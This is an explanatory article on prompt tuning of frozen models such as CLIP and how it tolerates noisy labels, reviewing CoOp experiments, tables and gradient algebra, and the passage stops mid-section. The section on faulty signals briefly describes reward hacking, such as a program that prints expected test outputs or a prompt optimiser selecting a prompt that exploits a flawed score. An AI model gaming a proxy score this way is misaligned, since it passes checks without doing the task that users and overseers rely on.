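# Prompt tuning with frozen pretrained models and its robustness to noisy or gameable training signals

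## What is trained, what stays frozen, and how a training signal goes wrong

Prompt tuning adapts a pretrained machine-learning model to a new task by training a short prompt, a handful of vectors that enter the model along with the input, while leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed it for language models, largely to save storage, since one copy of a big model can serve many tasks if each has its own small prompt. Later researchers noticed that prompt-tuned models also seem to be harmed less than models trained in the usual ways when some of the training labels are wrong. How far that extends to other kinds of bad training signal, and what causes it, is much less clear.

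A pretrained model is a neural network that has learned from a large, general dataset before being trained for a particular task. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. T5, a language model from Google, has up to 11 billion parameters. Adapting such a model means training it a little further on a much smaller dataset for the task. Adaptation methods differ mainly in which parameters they train.

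### What each method updates

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a move from the pretrained parameters Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀ (175 billion for GPT-3). In plain full fine-tuning, only the size of the training steps and the stopping point limit how far the model moves from its starting point.

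A linear probe freezes the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector of features, and trains only a linear classifier on top, with one weight vector for each class. Radford and colleagues chose linear probes over fine-tuning to measure the quality of CLIP's features. They argued that fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and so can hide what pretraining failed to learn.

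LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a pretrained d × k weight matrix W₀ and trains two smaller matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), whose product is added to it to give W₀ + BA. The rank r is usually tiny. For GPT-3, where d can be 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. For a square matrix of that size, rank two reduces the number of trainable parameters from about 151 million to about 49,000. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the pretrained one when training begins.

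The rank controls which changes LoRA can express. With the full rank for every weight matrix and trainable bias terms, LoRA can express roughly any change that full fine-tuning can, even though W₀ stays frozen. So freezing W₀ does not by itself limit what the adapted model can become, which depends on what the trainable part can express.

A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding. In prompt tuning, Lester and colleagues put a few extra vectors in front of these embeddings and train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each number in the direction that lowers the training error. The gradient passes back through the whole network to reach the extra vectors, but the network's own weights stay frozen. The trained vectors are called a soft prompt. They need not correspond to readable words, and in these experiments they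 mostly did not. For the largest T5 model, five such vectors contain 20,480 trainable numbers.

Researchers use the name "prompt tuning" a bit loosely. *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) applies it to a variant that adds learnable vectors at every layer and trains a task-specific classifier, so it has more trainable parameters than the original design. Both versions, like LoRA, are forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains a small set of parameters and freezes the rest.

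Soft prompts do not need labels, either. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, train a pool of them on a frozen language model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the final answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 when it is not. (They add a second reward to keep the prompts in the pool from all doing the same thing.)

Text prompt optimisation also leaves every weight unchanged, but it searches for better instructions in ordinary language. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a representative procedure. The optimiser picks a promising prompt from a pool, runs the system on a small batch of tasks, and collects a numerical score and written feedback, such as compiler errors or failed grading criteria. A language model uses both to rewrite the prompt. The new version joins the pool only if it scores better on the batch, and at the end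 the optimiser returns the prompt with the best average score on a separate validation set. The score therefore affects how a prompt is rewritten, whether the new version is kept, and which prompt is finally returned.

### How CLIP turns a prompt into a probability

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Pretraining pulled the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushed mismatched ones apart. To classify a photo, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a boxer", and checks which sentence's vector lies closest to the image's vector. This is zero-shot classification, since it uses no training examples from the task. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, give the probability of class i for an image x as

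$$p(y = i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(w_j, f)/\tau)}$$

Here f is the image vector, wᵢ is the text vector for class i, and K is the number of classes. The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The softmax turns the similarities into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing each by their sum. The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates the classes. Radford and colleagues let CLIP learn τ, starting from 0.07, and capped the scaling factor 1/τ at 100, so τ cannot fall below 0.01.

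Suppose a photo of a boxer has similarity 0.30 with the boxer sentence, 0.27 with the beagle sentence and 0.22 with the Siamese cat sentence (invented numbers). Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 30, 27 and 22. Only the differences matter, so the exponentials are in the ratio 1 : e⁻³ : e⁻⁸, or about 1 : 0.050 : 0.0003. Dividing each by their sum gives 95.2% for boxer, 4.7% for beagle and 0.03% for Siamese. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the same similarities would give about 51%, 33% and 16%.

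The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. For this photo, the loss is about 0.05 with the correct label, "boxer", and about 8 with the wrong label, "Siamese". A single wrong label can produce a much larger loss than a correct one, and how much training can reduce that loss depends on which parameters it can change.

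Zhou and colleagues call their version of prompt tuning for CLIP Context Optimization, or CoOp. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with learnable vectors, 16 by default, each of 512 numbers, which makes 8,192 trainable numbers in all. The name of the class follows them:

```
v1  v2  v3  ...  v16  boxer
v1  v2  v3  ...  v16  beagle
v1  v2  v3  ...  v16  Siamese
```

The vectors v1 to v16 are the same in every row. The last item is the classname token (some names need more than one), and it keeps its pretrained embedding. The learned context can still help, even though every class shares it. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" with no context could mean an athlete as easily as a dog breed, and shared vectors that convey "these are pets" would help with every breed.

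Sharing context vectors across classes also limits the effect of a wrong label. In a linear probe, a boxer mislabelled as a Siamese can shift the Siamese weight vector towards it without changing the other classes' vectors. In CoOp's default form, any change to the shared context vectors v1 to v16 alters the text vectors of all the classes together. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving each class its own context vectors, which suited some fine-grained tasks but removes this coupling.

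### Four kinds of faulty signal

The simplest fault is random label noise. For example, an annotator labeling pet photos occasionally clicks the wrong breed, with no pattern to the mistakes. Researchers usually simulate this with symmetric noise, replacing a fixed share of the labels with wrong ones drawn uniformly at random from the other classes.

Symmetric noise is milder than its rate suggests because it spreads the wrong labels evenly over all the other classes. The Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, for example, has 37 breeds of cat and dog. At 50% noise, half the boxer photos are still labeled "boxer", and the other half are split among 36 wrong breeds, so each wrong breed gets about 1.4%. The correct label is therefore 36 times as common as any wrong one. With noise rate η and K classes, the true class keeps a share of 1 − η and each wrong class gets η/(K − 1). The true class remains the most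 common label until η reaches (K − 1)/K, which is about 97% for 37 classes but only 50% for two.

If half of the boxer images are mislabelled, and all of those are labelled bulldog, the labels split evenly between the two breeds and counting them can't show which is right. Breaking the tie takes other information, perhaps what the model learned in pretraining. Asymmetric noise is closer to this case because it sends a class's errors to particular other classes. In *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) built a harder version called confusion noise, which gives each mislabelled image the wrong class that zero-shot CLIP scores highest. The prior knowledge that might break the tie then favours the wrong label.

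These shares describe the data as a whole, so a model that learns only the broad pattern will still rank "boxer" first under symmetric noise. But a sufficiently flexible network can also memorise each photo's label, including the wrong ones, and so lose the benefit of even a 36 to 1 lead for the correct label.

A spurious cue can mislead a model even when every label is correct. If all the boxer photos in a training set came from one breeder, who photographs the dogs against a red curtain, a model could score perfectly in training by detecting the curtain, then fail on a boxer at the beach. Radford and colleagues reason that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit a pattern found only in a dataset it never trained on. They add that it can still exploit a pattern that also appears in its pretraining data. In that case, freezing the model would preserve its reliance on the cue.

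People can also corrupt feedback deliberately. Suppose a drug company bribes a few of the people who rate a chatbot's answers. On questions about headaches, they prefer whichever answer names the company's pill, and they rate everything else honestly. The overall error rate could be tiny, far below any of the noise rates above, but every error would favor the pill on the one topic that matters to the company. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not average out these errors.

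A proxy score is a measured quantity that stands in for the real goal, and it can be exploited even if nobody makes a mistake or lies. Suppose a program earns full marks by passing five fixed tests. A useless program that only prints the five expected outputs would also earn full marks. Raising the score through such a flaw, without getting better at the intended task, is called reward hacking. The final-answer reward in the work of Xu and colleagues has a small flaw of this kind, since a response with bad reasoning and a lucky answer still receives a 1. Text prompt optimisation selects prompts by their scores, so it can select a prompt that exploits a flaw even though no weights change.

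### What counts as robust

Kim and colleagues define robustness to label noise as the preservation of performance under noisy labels. To test this, an experimenter corrupts the training labels, trains the model, and measures accuracy on a test set with correct labels. The amount of accuracy kept is an incomplete measure, because a method that learns very little from its labels will also lose very little when they are wrong.

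Wu and colleagues compared two methods on FGVCAircraft, a dataset of aircraft models: prompt tuning, and a linear classifier on frozen CLIP image features whose weights started from CLIP's text vectors. As label noise rose from zero to 50%, prompt tuning fell from 27.13% accuracy to 19.05%, while the classifier fell from 34.46% to 17.36%. Prompt tuning was more robust in the sense that it kept about 70% of its clean accuracy, while the classifier kept about half. But the classifier led by seven points on clean labels and trailed by less than two at 50% noise, so it is the better choice for fairly clean aircraft data. Zero-shot CLIP, which scored 17.28% in the same paper, is perfectly robust by this measure because it never sees a training label. Papers should therefore report clean accuracy next to accuracy under noise, and ideally the untrained model's accuracy too.

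Robustness also commonly means accuracy on data from new sources, and a similar mistake is possible there. Radford and colleagues adopt an existing distinction between relative robustness, which is any gain in accuracy on data from new sources, and effective robustness, which is a gain beyond what the model's accuracy on familiar data would predict.

### Is freezing the cause?

Wu and colleagues found that prompt tuning for CLIP resists label noise better than linear probes do, and they attribute this to the fixed classname tokens together with CLIP's pretraining. Only the first of these causes involves freezing. Pretraining alone can't explain a gap between two methods that start from the same pretrained model, as prompt tuning and full fine-tuning can. It may still be necessary, since freezing a model helps only if the model has already learned something useful for the task.

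Kim and colleagues offer limited capacity as another explanation. The PEFT methods they tested, including LoRA and prompt tuning, had trouble memorising wrong labels because they had so few trainable parameters. The same limit made it harder for them to learn from the correct labels in a noisy dataset. If capacity explains the robustness, a high-rank LoRA should lose it even though the original weights stay frozen.

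How robust a method looks also depends on when training stops. Networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples first and mislabelled ones later, so a short run can look robust whatever the method. Kim and colleagues trained with 60% symmetric noise on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five sentiment classes. Full fine-tuning peaked at 47.9% accuracy and averaged 35.5% over the last few epochs (passes through the data), while LoRA peaked at 48.2% and averaged 46.1%. The peaks are practically tied, and nearly all of the difference arises after them. Finding the peak in practice requires some trustworthy labels, which someone with noisy data may not have. Lester and colleagues chose their prompts by early stopping, so some of the prompt-tuning literature already includes this safeguard.

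Prompts trained on a frozen model can overfit even when the labels are clean. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CoOp's learned context does not generalize well to classes missing from its training data, even within the same dataset. An experiment to isolate the effect of freezing would have to start every method from the same pretrained model, give each the same trainable capacity, stop training at comparable points, and vary only which parts are trained.

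## Label-noise experiments on CLIP that unfreeze one component at a time

The claim that prompt tuning tolerates wrong labels comes mainly from Wu and colleagues, who also came fairly close to isolating the effect of freezing. They started several variants from the same CLIP model and varied which part they trained. They did not match the variants' capacity, and they used a model from 2021, mostly with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the smallest of CLIP's ResNets.

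### Sixteen images per class

Each training set has 16 images per class. OxfordPets has 37 breeds, for a total of 592 photos. UCF101 has 101 human actions, for a total of 1,616 images, each a single frame from a video clip. The experimenters corrupted 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the labels with symmetric noise. A setting in their released code specifies the number of mislabeled images per class, so 12.5% means exactly two out of 16.

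Prompt tuning uses the default CoOp design with 16 shared vectors and runs for 50 epochs. The reported accuracies are averages over four runs with different training sets.

Even at 50%, symmetric noise leaves the correct label far more common than any single wrong one, so the experiment mostly measures whether a method memorises individual labelling errors.

### The full fine-tuning baseline is not CLIP

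Wu and colleagues first compare prompt tuning, a linear probe on CLIP's image features and full fine-tuning on UCF101 and DTD (47 kinds of texture). The three methods perform similarly when the labels are correct. At 25% and 50% label noise, the linear probe and the fine-tuned model lose much more accuracy than prompt tuning does.

The fine-tuned model is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photos labelled with 1,000 classes, and was never trained on CLIP's captions. The comparison therefore changes both the pretraining and the set of trained parameters, so we can't tell which of the two made the difference.

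A like-for-like baseline might have been hard to build with so few images. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 16 correctly labelled images per ImageNet class, accuracy fell from 58.18% to 18.28%. A method that does this badly on clean labels tells us very little about noise. (A gentler training recipe might have done better.)

### Six ways to train the same model

The more useful experiments keep CLIP throughout and leave its image encoder frozen. They differ in how training can change the class vectors, the text-side vectors that CLIP compares with each image:

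- A linear classifier with random starting weights ignores the text encoder and learns one vector per class from scratch.
- A linear classifier with text-derived starting weights begins with the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces for a handwritten prompt, then trains them freely.
- The fine-tuned text encoder keeps the handwritten prompt fixed and trains all 63 million parameters of the network that reads it.
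- The learned classname freezes the text encoder and the words "A photo of a", and trains only the classname token.
- The fully learned prompt trains the classname token together with the 16 shared vectors.
- Standard prompt tuning trains only the 16 shared vectors.

The table gives the test accuracy that Wu and colleagues report for each, in per cent, at four noise rates.

| What training changes | Pets, 0% | Pets, 12.5% | Pets, 25% | Pets, 50% | UCF101, 0% | UCF101, 12.5% | UCF101, 25% | UCF101, 50% |
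|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, random start | 74.82 | 64.10 | 55.96 | 36.63 | 67.16 | 58.33 | 50.34 | 31.07 |
| Linear classifier, text-derived start | 81.47 | 70.29 | 61.87 | 44.21 | 71.87 | 64.12 | 54.79 | 38.01 |
| Text encoder | 84.38 | 70.73 | 61.11 | 41.21 | 73.74 | 64.52 | 56.10 | 37.88 |
| Classname token only | 85.04 | 77.02 | 71.03 | 53.15 | 72.73 | 65.64 | 58.91 | 44.55 |
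| Whole prompt | 85.39 | 74.00 | 68.66 | 50.50 | 73.02 | 64.31 | 57.11 | 40.42 |
| Shared vectors only (prompt tuning) | 87.89 | 84.62 | 81.20 | 73.13 | 73.12 | 68.73 | 67.66 | 60.93 |

The two linear classifiers have the same trainable parameters, so comparing them isolates the effect of their starting weights. Starting from CLIP's text vectors raises accuracy on Pets by about seven points with clean labels and about eight at 50% noise. Both classifiers lose 37 or 38 points between those two noise rates, so the better start has little effect on how much accuracy falls with noise.

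The text-derived classifier should start at about the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP, which is 85.77% on Pets. Training on 592 correct labels leaves it at 81.47%, so it overfits even without label noise, because nothing keeps its weights near their starting values.

Fine-tuning the text encoder gives the best clean accuracy of the six methods on UCF101 but one of the worst results at 50% noise. Its accuracy there is about the same as that of the text-derived classifier, which trains only one vector per class, so the number of trainable parameters does not explain which methods collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the text encoder has to stay frozen. Presumably a network with 63 million parameters can move the vector for "Siamese" almost independently of the vector for "boxer", much as a linear classifier can.

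Freezing both encoders is not enough to make training robust to label noise, though. The learned classname and prompt tuning both leave CLIP's networks untouched and train only vectors at the text encoder's input. On UCF101 their clean accuracies are nearly identical, at 72.73% and 73.12%, but at 50% noise the learned classname falls to 44.55% and prompt tuning only to 60.93%. On Pets the gap at 50% noise is 20 points, compared with a variation between runs of about four points for prompt tuning.

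Training the whole prompt gives slightly worse results at 50% label noise than training only the classname tokens, on all seven datasets for which the supplement reports both. Training the 16 shared vectors, as prompt tuning does, therefore does not protect against noise when the classname tokens are also trained.

### Fixed names or shared vectors

Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the fixed classname token. The frozen text encoder turns class names into vectors, placing similar breeds close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Keeping the names fixed preserves much of this arrangement, so a wrong label can't easily move one class out of place. In their terms, the name regularises the model, meaning that it keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely.

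An experiment with random prompts shows how much the class name contributes. The researchers filled the 16 context positions with random vectors, did no training, and averaged the accuracy over 100 such prompts. CLIP still classified 40.93% of the Pets images and 32.93% of the UCF101 images correctly, compared with about 3% and 1% for guessing. The name and the frozen encoder therefore supply a good deal of information about the class even when the context is gibberish. The context matters too, since accuracy on Pets had a spread of 11 points across prompts.

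*Unsupervised Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Chu and Wei, 2022) had already offered a rival explanation, attributing the robustness to the fact that all classes share the same learned vectors. Errors in a few classes then matter less, because good labels from the other classes train the same prompt.

The six variants cannot separate these two explanations. Standard prompt tuning keeps the class names fixed and trains only context vectors shared by all classes. The fragile variants train either parameters that belong to a single class or the text encoder, which is large enough to treat the classes separately. None of the six combines fixed names with separate context vectors for each class. Such a prompt should stay robust to noise if fixed names protect the model, but should collapse like the learned classname if the protection comes from sharing.

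Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a comparison using class-specific context. The experiment would have been easy to run, since Zhou and colleagues had already built class-specific prompts and the code for the noise experiments has a switch for them. Until someone runs it, the safer reading is that prompt tuning benefits from having no trainable part specific to a single class.

### Where freezing helps most

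Comparing prompt tuning only with other trained models leaves out zero-shot CLIP, which needs no training. Wu and colleagues report zero-shot accuracies in their section on unsupervised training, and these considerably change how the noise results should be interpreted. The last column below is prompt tuning's accuracy minus the learned classname's, both at 50% noise.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Prompt tuning, 0% noise | Prompt tuning, 50% noise | Learned classname, 50% noise | Gain from fixing the name |
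|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 86.29 | 90.65 | 70.13 | 48.64 | 21.5 |
| OxfordPets | 85.77 | 87.89 | 73.13 | 53.15 | 20.0 |
| Food101 | 77.31 | 76.99 | 64.30 | 41.73 | 22.6 |
| Flowers102 | 66.14 | 91.71 | 71.80 | 61.79 | 10.0 |
| UCF101 | 61.46 | 73.12 | 60.93 | 44.55 | 16.4 |
| DTD | 42.32 | 62.86 | 46.19 | 35.43 | 10.8 |
| FGVCAircraft | 17.28 | 27.13 | 19.05 | 17.63 | 1.4 |

At 50% noise, prompt tuning beats zero-shot CLIP on only three of these datasets: Flowers102, DTD and FGVCAircraft. On ImageNet it falls just short, with 57.97% against 58.18%. On Pets, two wrong labels in every 16 are enough to lower its accuracy to 84.62%, below the 85.77% that CLIP achieves with a hand-written prompt and no training.

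Part of the shortfall may come from starting with random vectors. Random prompts average about 41% on Pets, while a handwritten prompt starts at 86%. Training with half the labels wrong still reached 73%, so it extracted a lot from the correct half. The starting point seems not to matter with clean labels, since Zhou and colleagues got the same average accuracy from random vectors and from the words "a photo of a", but it might matter more under heavy noise.

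Wu and colleagues found something similar when they varied the number of learned vectors. At 50% noise, a prompt with no learned vectors, only the class name, was more accurate than some of the trained prompts. Its accuracy comes entirely from pretraining, as with any zero-shot classifier. They suggest that a fixed prompt may be better when the noise is very strong.

The last column of the table is also consistent with the idea that freezing helps by preserving useful knowledge. Fixing the classname adds 20 points or more on the three datasets where zero-shot CLIP does best, and almost nothing on FGVCAircraft, where it does worst. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because there are only seven datasets and they differ in many other respects. Flowers102 also gains less than its zero-shot accuracy would suggest.

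Prompt tuning does less well on FGVCAircraft, where that knowledge is poor. With a random context, the names of the dataset's 100 classes give CLIP an accuracy of only 3.43%. On clean labels, prompt tuning has the worst result of the six variants, while the fine-tuned text encoder reaches 35.30% and the randomly initialized linear classifier reaches 30.38%. At 25% noise, the text encoder still beats prompt tuning, by 25.31% to 23.34%. Prompt tuning takes the lead only at 50% noise, where it beats the learned classname by 1.4 points.

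So the paper's claim that prompt tuning beat all the alternatives at every noise rate is too strong. With clean labels, prompt tuning also loses to the fine-tuned text encoder, narrowly on UCF101 and DTD and by about three points on Flowers102.

Zhou and colleagues, who invented the method, had described it as "sensitive to noisy labels" because it did not do well against the handwritten prompt on Food101. Some of Food101's training images come with wrong labels, so its 0% column is not really free of noise. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Zhou and colleagues compared prompt tuning with zero-shot CLIP, while the other paper mainly compares it with other trained models. Zhou and colleagues also trained for 200 epochs at 16 images per class, four times as long as the other paper, which leaves more time to memorise mistakes.

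Changing the image encoder made little difference to the overall pattern. With ViT-B/32, a transformer, the accuracy of prompt tuning fell from 89.10% to 75.50% on Pets and from 78.12% to 65.75% on UCF101. But Wu and colleagues report the component-by-component comparison only for ResNet-50.

### How hard a wrong label pushes

To see why prompt tuning resists the noise, Wu and colleagues measured gradients during training at a 50% noise rate. In each epoch, they fed the model 64 correctly labelled images and 64 mislabelled ones, and computed the length (L2 norm) of the gradient that each group produced on the trainable parameters. They then divided the mislabelled group's gradient length by the correct group's. A ratio above one means that the wrong labels influence training more than the right ones. On all four datasets tested, the ratio was lower for prompt tuning than for a linear probe.

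Some algebra makes this plausible. Write sᵢ for the similarity between the image and class i, pᵢ for the probability CLIP gives that class, and yᵢ for the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the others). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss L on a shared prompt vector v is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - y_i)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial v}$$

In the earlier example, the model gave the boxer photo probabilities of 95.2% for boxer, 4.7% for beagle and 0.03% for Siamese. If the photo's label is "boxer", the absolute values of the three factors pᵢ − yᵢ add up to about 0.1. If the label is "Siamese", they add up to about 2.0, so the wrong label initially has roughly 20 times the influence.

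A linear probe applies each factor to a separate weight vector, while prompt tuning applies them all to the shared prompt v. The factors sum to zero because the probabilities and the labels each sum to one. If a change in v raised every similarity equally, the gradient would therefore be zero. A wrong label can move the prompt only to the extent that changing v affects the classes' similarities differently. Random wrong labels also tend to push the prompt in conflicting directions, while correct labels push it in more similar ones.

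In *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient at the scaled similarities, before the shared prompt combines it. On Caltech101 with 60% symmetric noise, mislabelled images produced values close to the maximum of 2, far larger than those from correctly labelled images. They describe prompt tuning as highly sensitive to noise, and in their experiments, which use full training sets and a larger image encoder, it falls below zero-shot CLIP when the noise is heavy. The large gradients are compatible with the finding that a shared prompt transmits less of the gradient from wrong labels than a linear probe does, because they were measured before the prompt combined them.

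The gradient ratio is weaker evidence for the role of the fixed classname. According to the abstract, the fixed tokens reduce the gradients from noisy samples, but the ratio is compared only between prompt tuning and a linear probe, which differ in several ways. Measuring the ratio for the learned classname would have tested the explanation directly.

### Wrong labels that CLIP finds plausible

Real labelling mistakes are rarely uniform, because people and models confuse things that look alike. Wu and colleagues imitate this with confusion noise, which replaces correct labels with the wrong classes CLIP is most likely to predict. If prompt tuning is robust because of CLIP's prior knowledge, noise that exploits errors in that knowledge should hurt it badly.

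Confusion noise hurt prompt tuning more than random noise did, but by less than one might expect. At 50% noise on Pets, prompt tuning reached 66.55% with confusion noise and 73.13% with random noise. On UCF101 it scored about two points lower with confusion noise, 59.11% against 60.93%. The differences on Food101 and DTD were under half a point, well within the variation between runs, and on Caltech101 the score was marginally higher with confusion noise.

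One possible reason is that plausible wrong labels contradict the model's predictions less. Labelling the boxer photo "beagle" produces a cross-entropy loss of about 3, compared with about 8 for "Siamese". The wrong labels for each breed may also have stayed fairly spread out, if photos of the same breed resemble a range of other breeds. Giving all the mislabelled photos in a class the same wrong label would be a harder test.

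The linear probe in this experiment dropped from 46.42% to 41.39% on Pets, losing slightly fewer points than prompt tuning. On Flowers102 it dropped much further, from 68.92% to 45.94%, while prompt tuning dropped from 71.80% to 69.63%. Under confusion noise, prompt tuning scored higher on all seven datasets in the supplement.

These probe scores differ from those of the linear classifiers in the component comparison, even though both kinds of model put a linear layer on frozen CLIP image features. With 50% random noise on Flowers102, the probe scores 68.92% and the randomly initialized linear classifier scores 37.74%. Prompt tuning therefore leads the probe by 3 points and the linear classifier by 34. On FGVCAircraft, the probe beats prompt tuning under random noise, 21.98% to 19.05%. The two sets of linear scores probably differ because the layers were trained differently. If so, the size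 of prompt tuning's advantage depends heavily on how well the baseline was trained. This problem does not affect comparisons between different kinds of prompt.

### A loss that discounts disagreement

Freezing is one way to limit the influence of a wrong label, and changing the loss function is another. Wu and colleagues combined prompt tuning with generalised cross-entropy, which comes from Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. If p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, the loss is

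$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As q approaches zero, generalised cross-entropy becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is the mean absolute error up to a constant factor. Ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches zero, but generalised cross-entropy never exceeds 1/q.

The gradient of this loss equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the value used in both papers, the boxer photo keeps 97% of its cross-entropy gradient when labeled correctly and about 0.4% when labeled "Siamese". Measured at the scaled similarities, the wrong label's gradient is 20 times as large as the correct label's under cross-entropy, but less than a tenth as large under this loss.

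The loss also discounts correct labels on photos that the model misjudges, because it cannot distinguish them from wrong labels, and the model has the most to learn from those photos. Zhang and Sabuncu saw this when they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With mean absolute error, the best accuracy over 2,000 epochs was 38.29%, while cross-entropy passed that level within seven epochs. They set the generalised loss's parameter to 0.7 as a compromise between the two. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels in certain classes switched to similar classes, the generalised loss reached 76.74% accuracy and cross-entropy 80.11%, so the generalised loss offers less protection against systematic confusions than against random errors.

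Wu and colleagues found that the loss made both prompt tuning and linear probes on CLIP more robust to random label noise, and that prompt tuning with the new loss did best at high noise rates. Two other noise-robust losses also helped, though slightly less. The improvement suggests that wrong labels still have a fair amount of influence even when parts of the model are frozen. If a fixed classname already blocked most of that influence, changing the loss would make little difference.

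### Training CLIP on its own guesses

If prompt tuning tolerates wrong labels, it might be able to learn from labels that CLIP produces itself. Huang and colleagues had proposed a method that does this, called UPL. CLIP first classifies unlabelled images using a handwritten prompt. For each class, UPL keeps the 16 images with the highest confidence and uses CLIP's predictions as their labels, known as pseudo-labels. It then trains several prompts on these images from different random starts and averages their outputs to make the final prediction.

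Wu and colleagues reasoned that selecting the most confident labels doesn't take advantage of prompt tuning's tolerance for noise. Their version picks 16 images at random from those CLIP assigned to each class, which gives more varied images but more wrong labels. It trains with generalised cross-entropy. Averaged over eight datasets, it scores 64.6%, compared with 62.9% for their run of UPL and 61.8% for zero-shot CLIP. Random selection with ordinary cross-entropy scores 63.8%, so both changes seem to contribute.

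The paper reports the quality of the pseudo-labels only for Caltech101, where 93% of UPL's were correct and 83% of the new method's were. UPL also scored higher on that dataset, with 90.10% against 88.07%. This does not fit the paper's comment that the extra errors did no harm and that the more varied images improved the result, though the comment may describe some of the other datasets. On FGVCAircraft, where CLIP's guesses are mostly wrong, all three ways of training on them did worse than no training.

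DTD also accounts for about two thirds of the new method's average advantage over UPL. Wu and colleagues report 37.47% for UPL on that dataset and 46.69% for their own method. In the original UPL paper, Huang and colleagues report 46.57% for UPL on DTD. Their averaging of 16 prompts instead of four can't explain the nine-point gap, since even their single prompts scored about 46%.

If we use the original UPL figures for all eight datasets, UPL's average rises to 64.5%, against 64.6% for the new method, and each is more accurate on four datasets. The comparison is rough because the code and ensemble sizes differ. Still, the near tie is some evidence that prompt tuning can tolerate noisier pseudo-labels without losing accuracy on average, though it gives little reason to prefer them.

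## Later vision-language experiments with heavier and more realistic label noise

Later experiments found plain prompt tuning much more fragile. In *NLPrompt*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same CoOp design as Wu and colleagues, with the same ResNet-50 encoder and 16 images per class. At 50% symmetric noise, it scored 47.03% on OxfordPets and 49.73% on UCF101, compared with the 73.13% and 60.93% that Wu and colleagues had reported.

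The most likely reason is training time. Wu and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and Pan and colleagues for 200, giving Pan's prompts four times as long to memorise wrong labels. In the earlier paper, the fine-tuned text encoder scored 41.21% on Pets, so the longer run removed most of the lead that freezing seemed to give prompt tuning. The text encoder's accuracy might also have fallen further by 200 epochs. Training time can't fully explain the difference, though, because the two papers' results for Caltech101 and Flowers102 are within two points of each other.

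The papers also spread the noise differently. Wu and colleagues put the same number of wrong labels in every class, while Pan and colleagues scattered them at random over the training set. At 75% noise, each class of 16 images has four correct labels under an even spread, but about 6% of classes have at most one under random scattering. The difference strongly affects JoAPR, which Guo and Gu published in 2024. As Pan and colleagues describe it, JoAPR separates clean from noisy images by their training losses, corrects the suspicious labels and retrains. On DTD with 75% noise, it scored 46.30% with the even spread and 29.90% with the random one. At 50% noise its two scores were almost identical, so the spread probably doesn't explain the gap on Pets.

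More training images help even when most of the labels are wrong. Li and colleagues trained on full datasets, for 50 epochs and with a larger encoder. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite image, plain prompt tuning reached 76.03% at 80% symmetric noise, above zero-shot CLIP's 42.91%. With 16 images per class and 75% noise, Pan and colleagues got 26.70%. The full set has about 1,350 images per class, so 80% noise leaves roughly 270 correct labels against 120 for each wrong class, a narrow but dependable lead. With 16 images, 75% noise leaves about four correct labels against one or two for each wrong class, and chance can easily reverse that lead.

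Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing is Believing* that freezing might even make label noise more harmful, because frozen encoders leave all the adaptation to a few prompt vectors, which then receive all the gradients from wrong labels. The component comparison by Wu and colleagues is evidence against this, since accuracy fell when they trained the text encoder's 63 million parameters instead.

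### How absolute error limits a wrong label

The main remedy in NLPrompt is to replace cross-entropy with mean absolute error, the limiting case of the generalised cross-entropy that Wu and colleagues had tried. With pᵢ and yᵢ as before, and p_y for the probability of the labelled class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |y_i - p_i| = 2(1 - p_y)$$

It can never exceed 2. The gradients on the scaled similarity zᵢ, which is sᵢ/τ in the earlier notation, are

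$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{MAE}}}{\partial z_i} = 2p_y\,(p_i - y_i)$$

So absolute error multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by twice the probability that the model already gives to the label.

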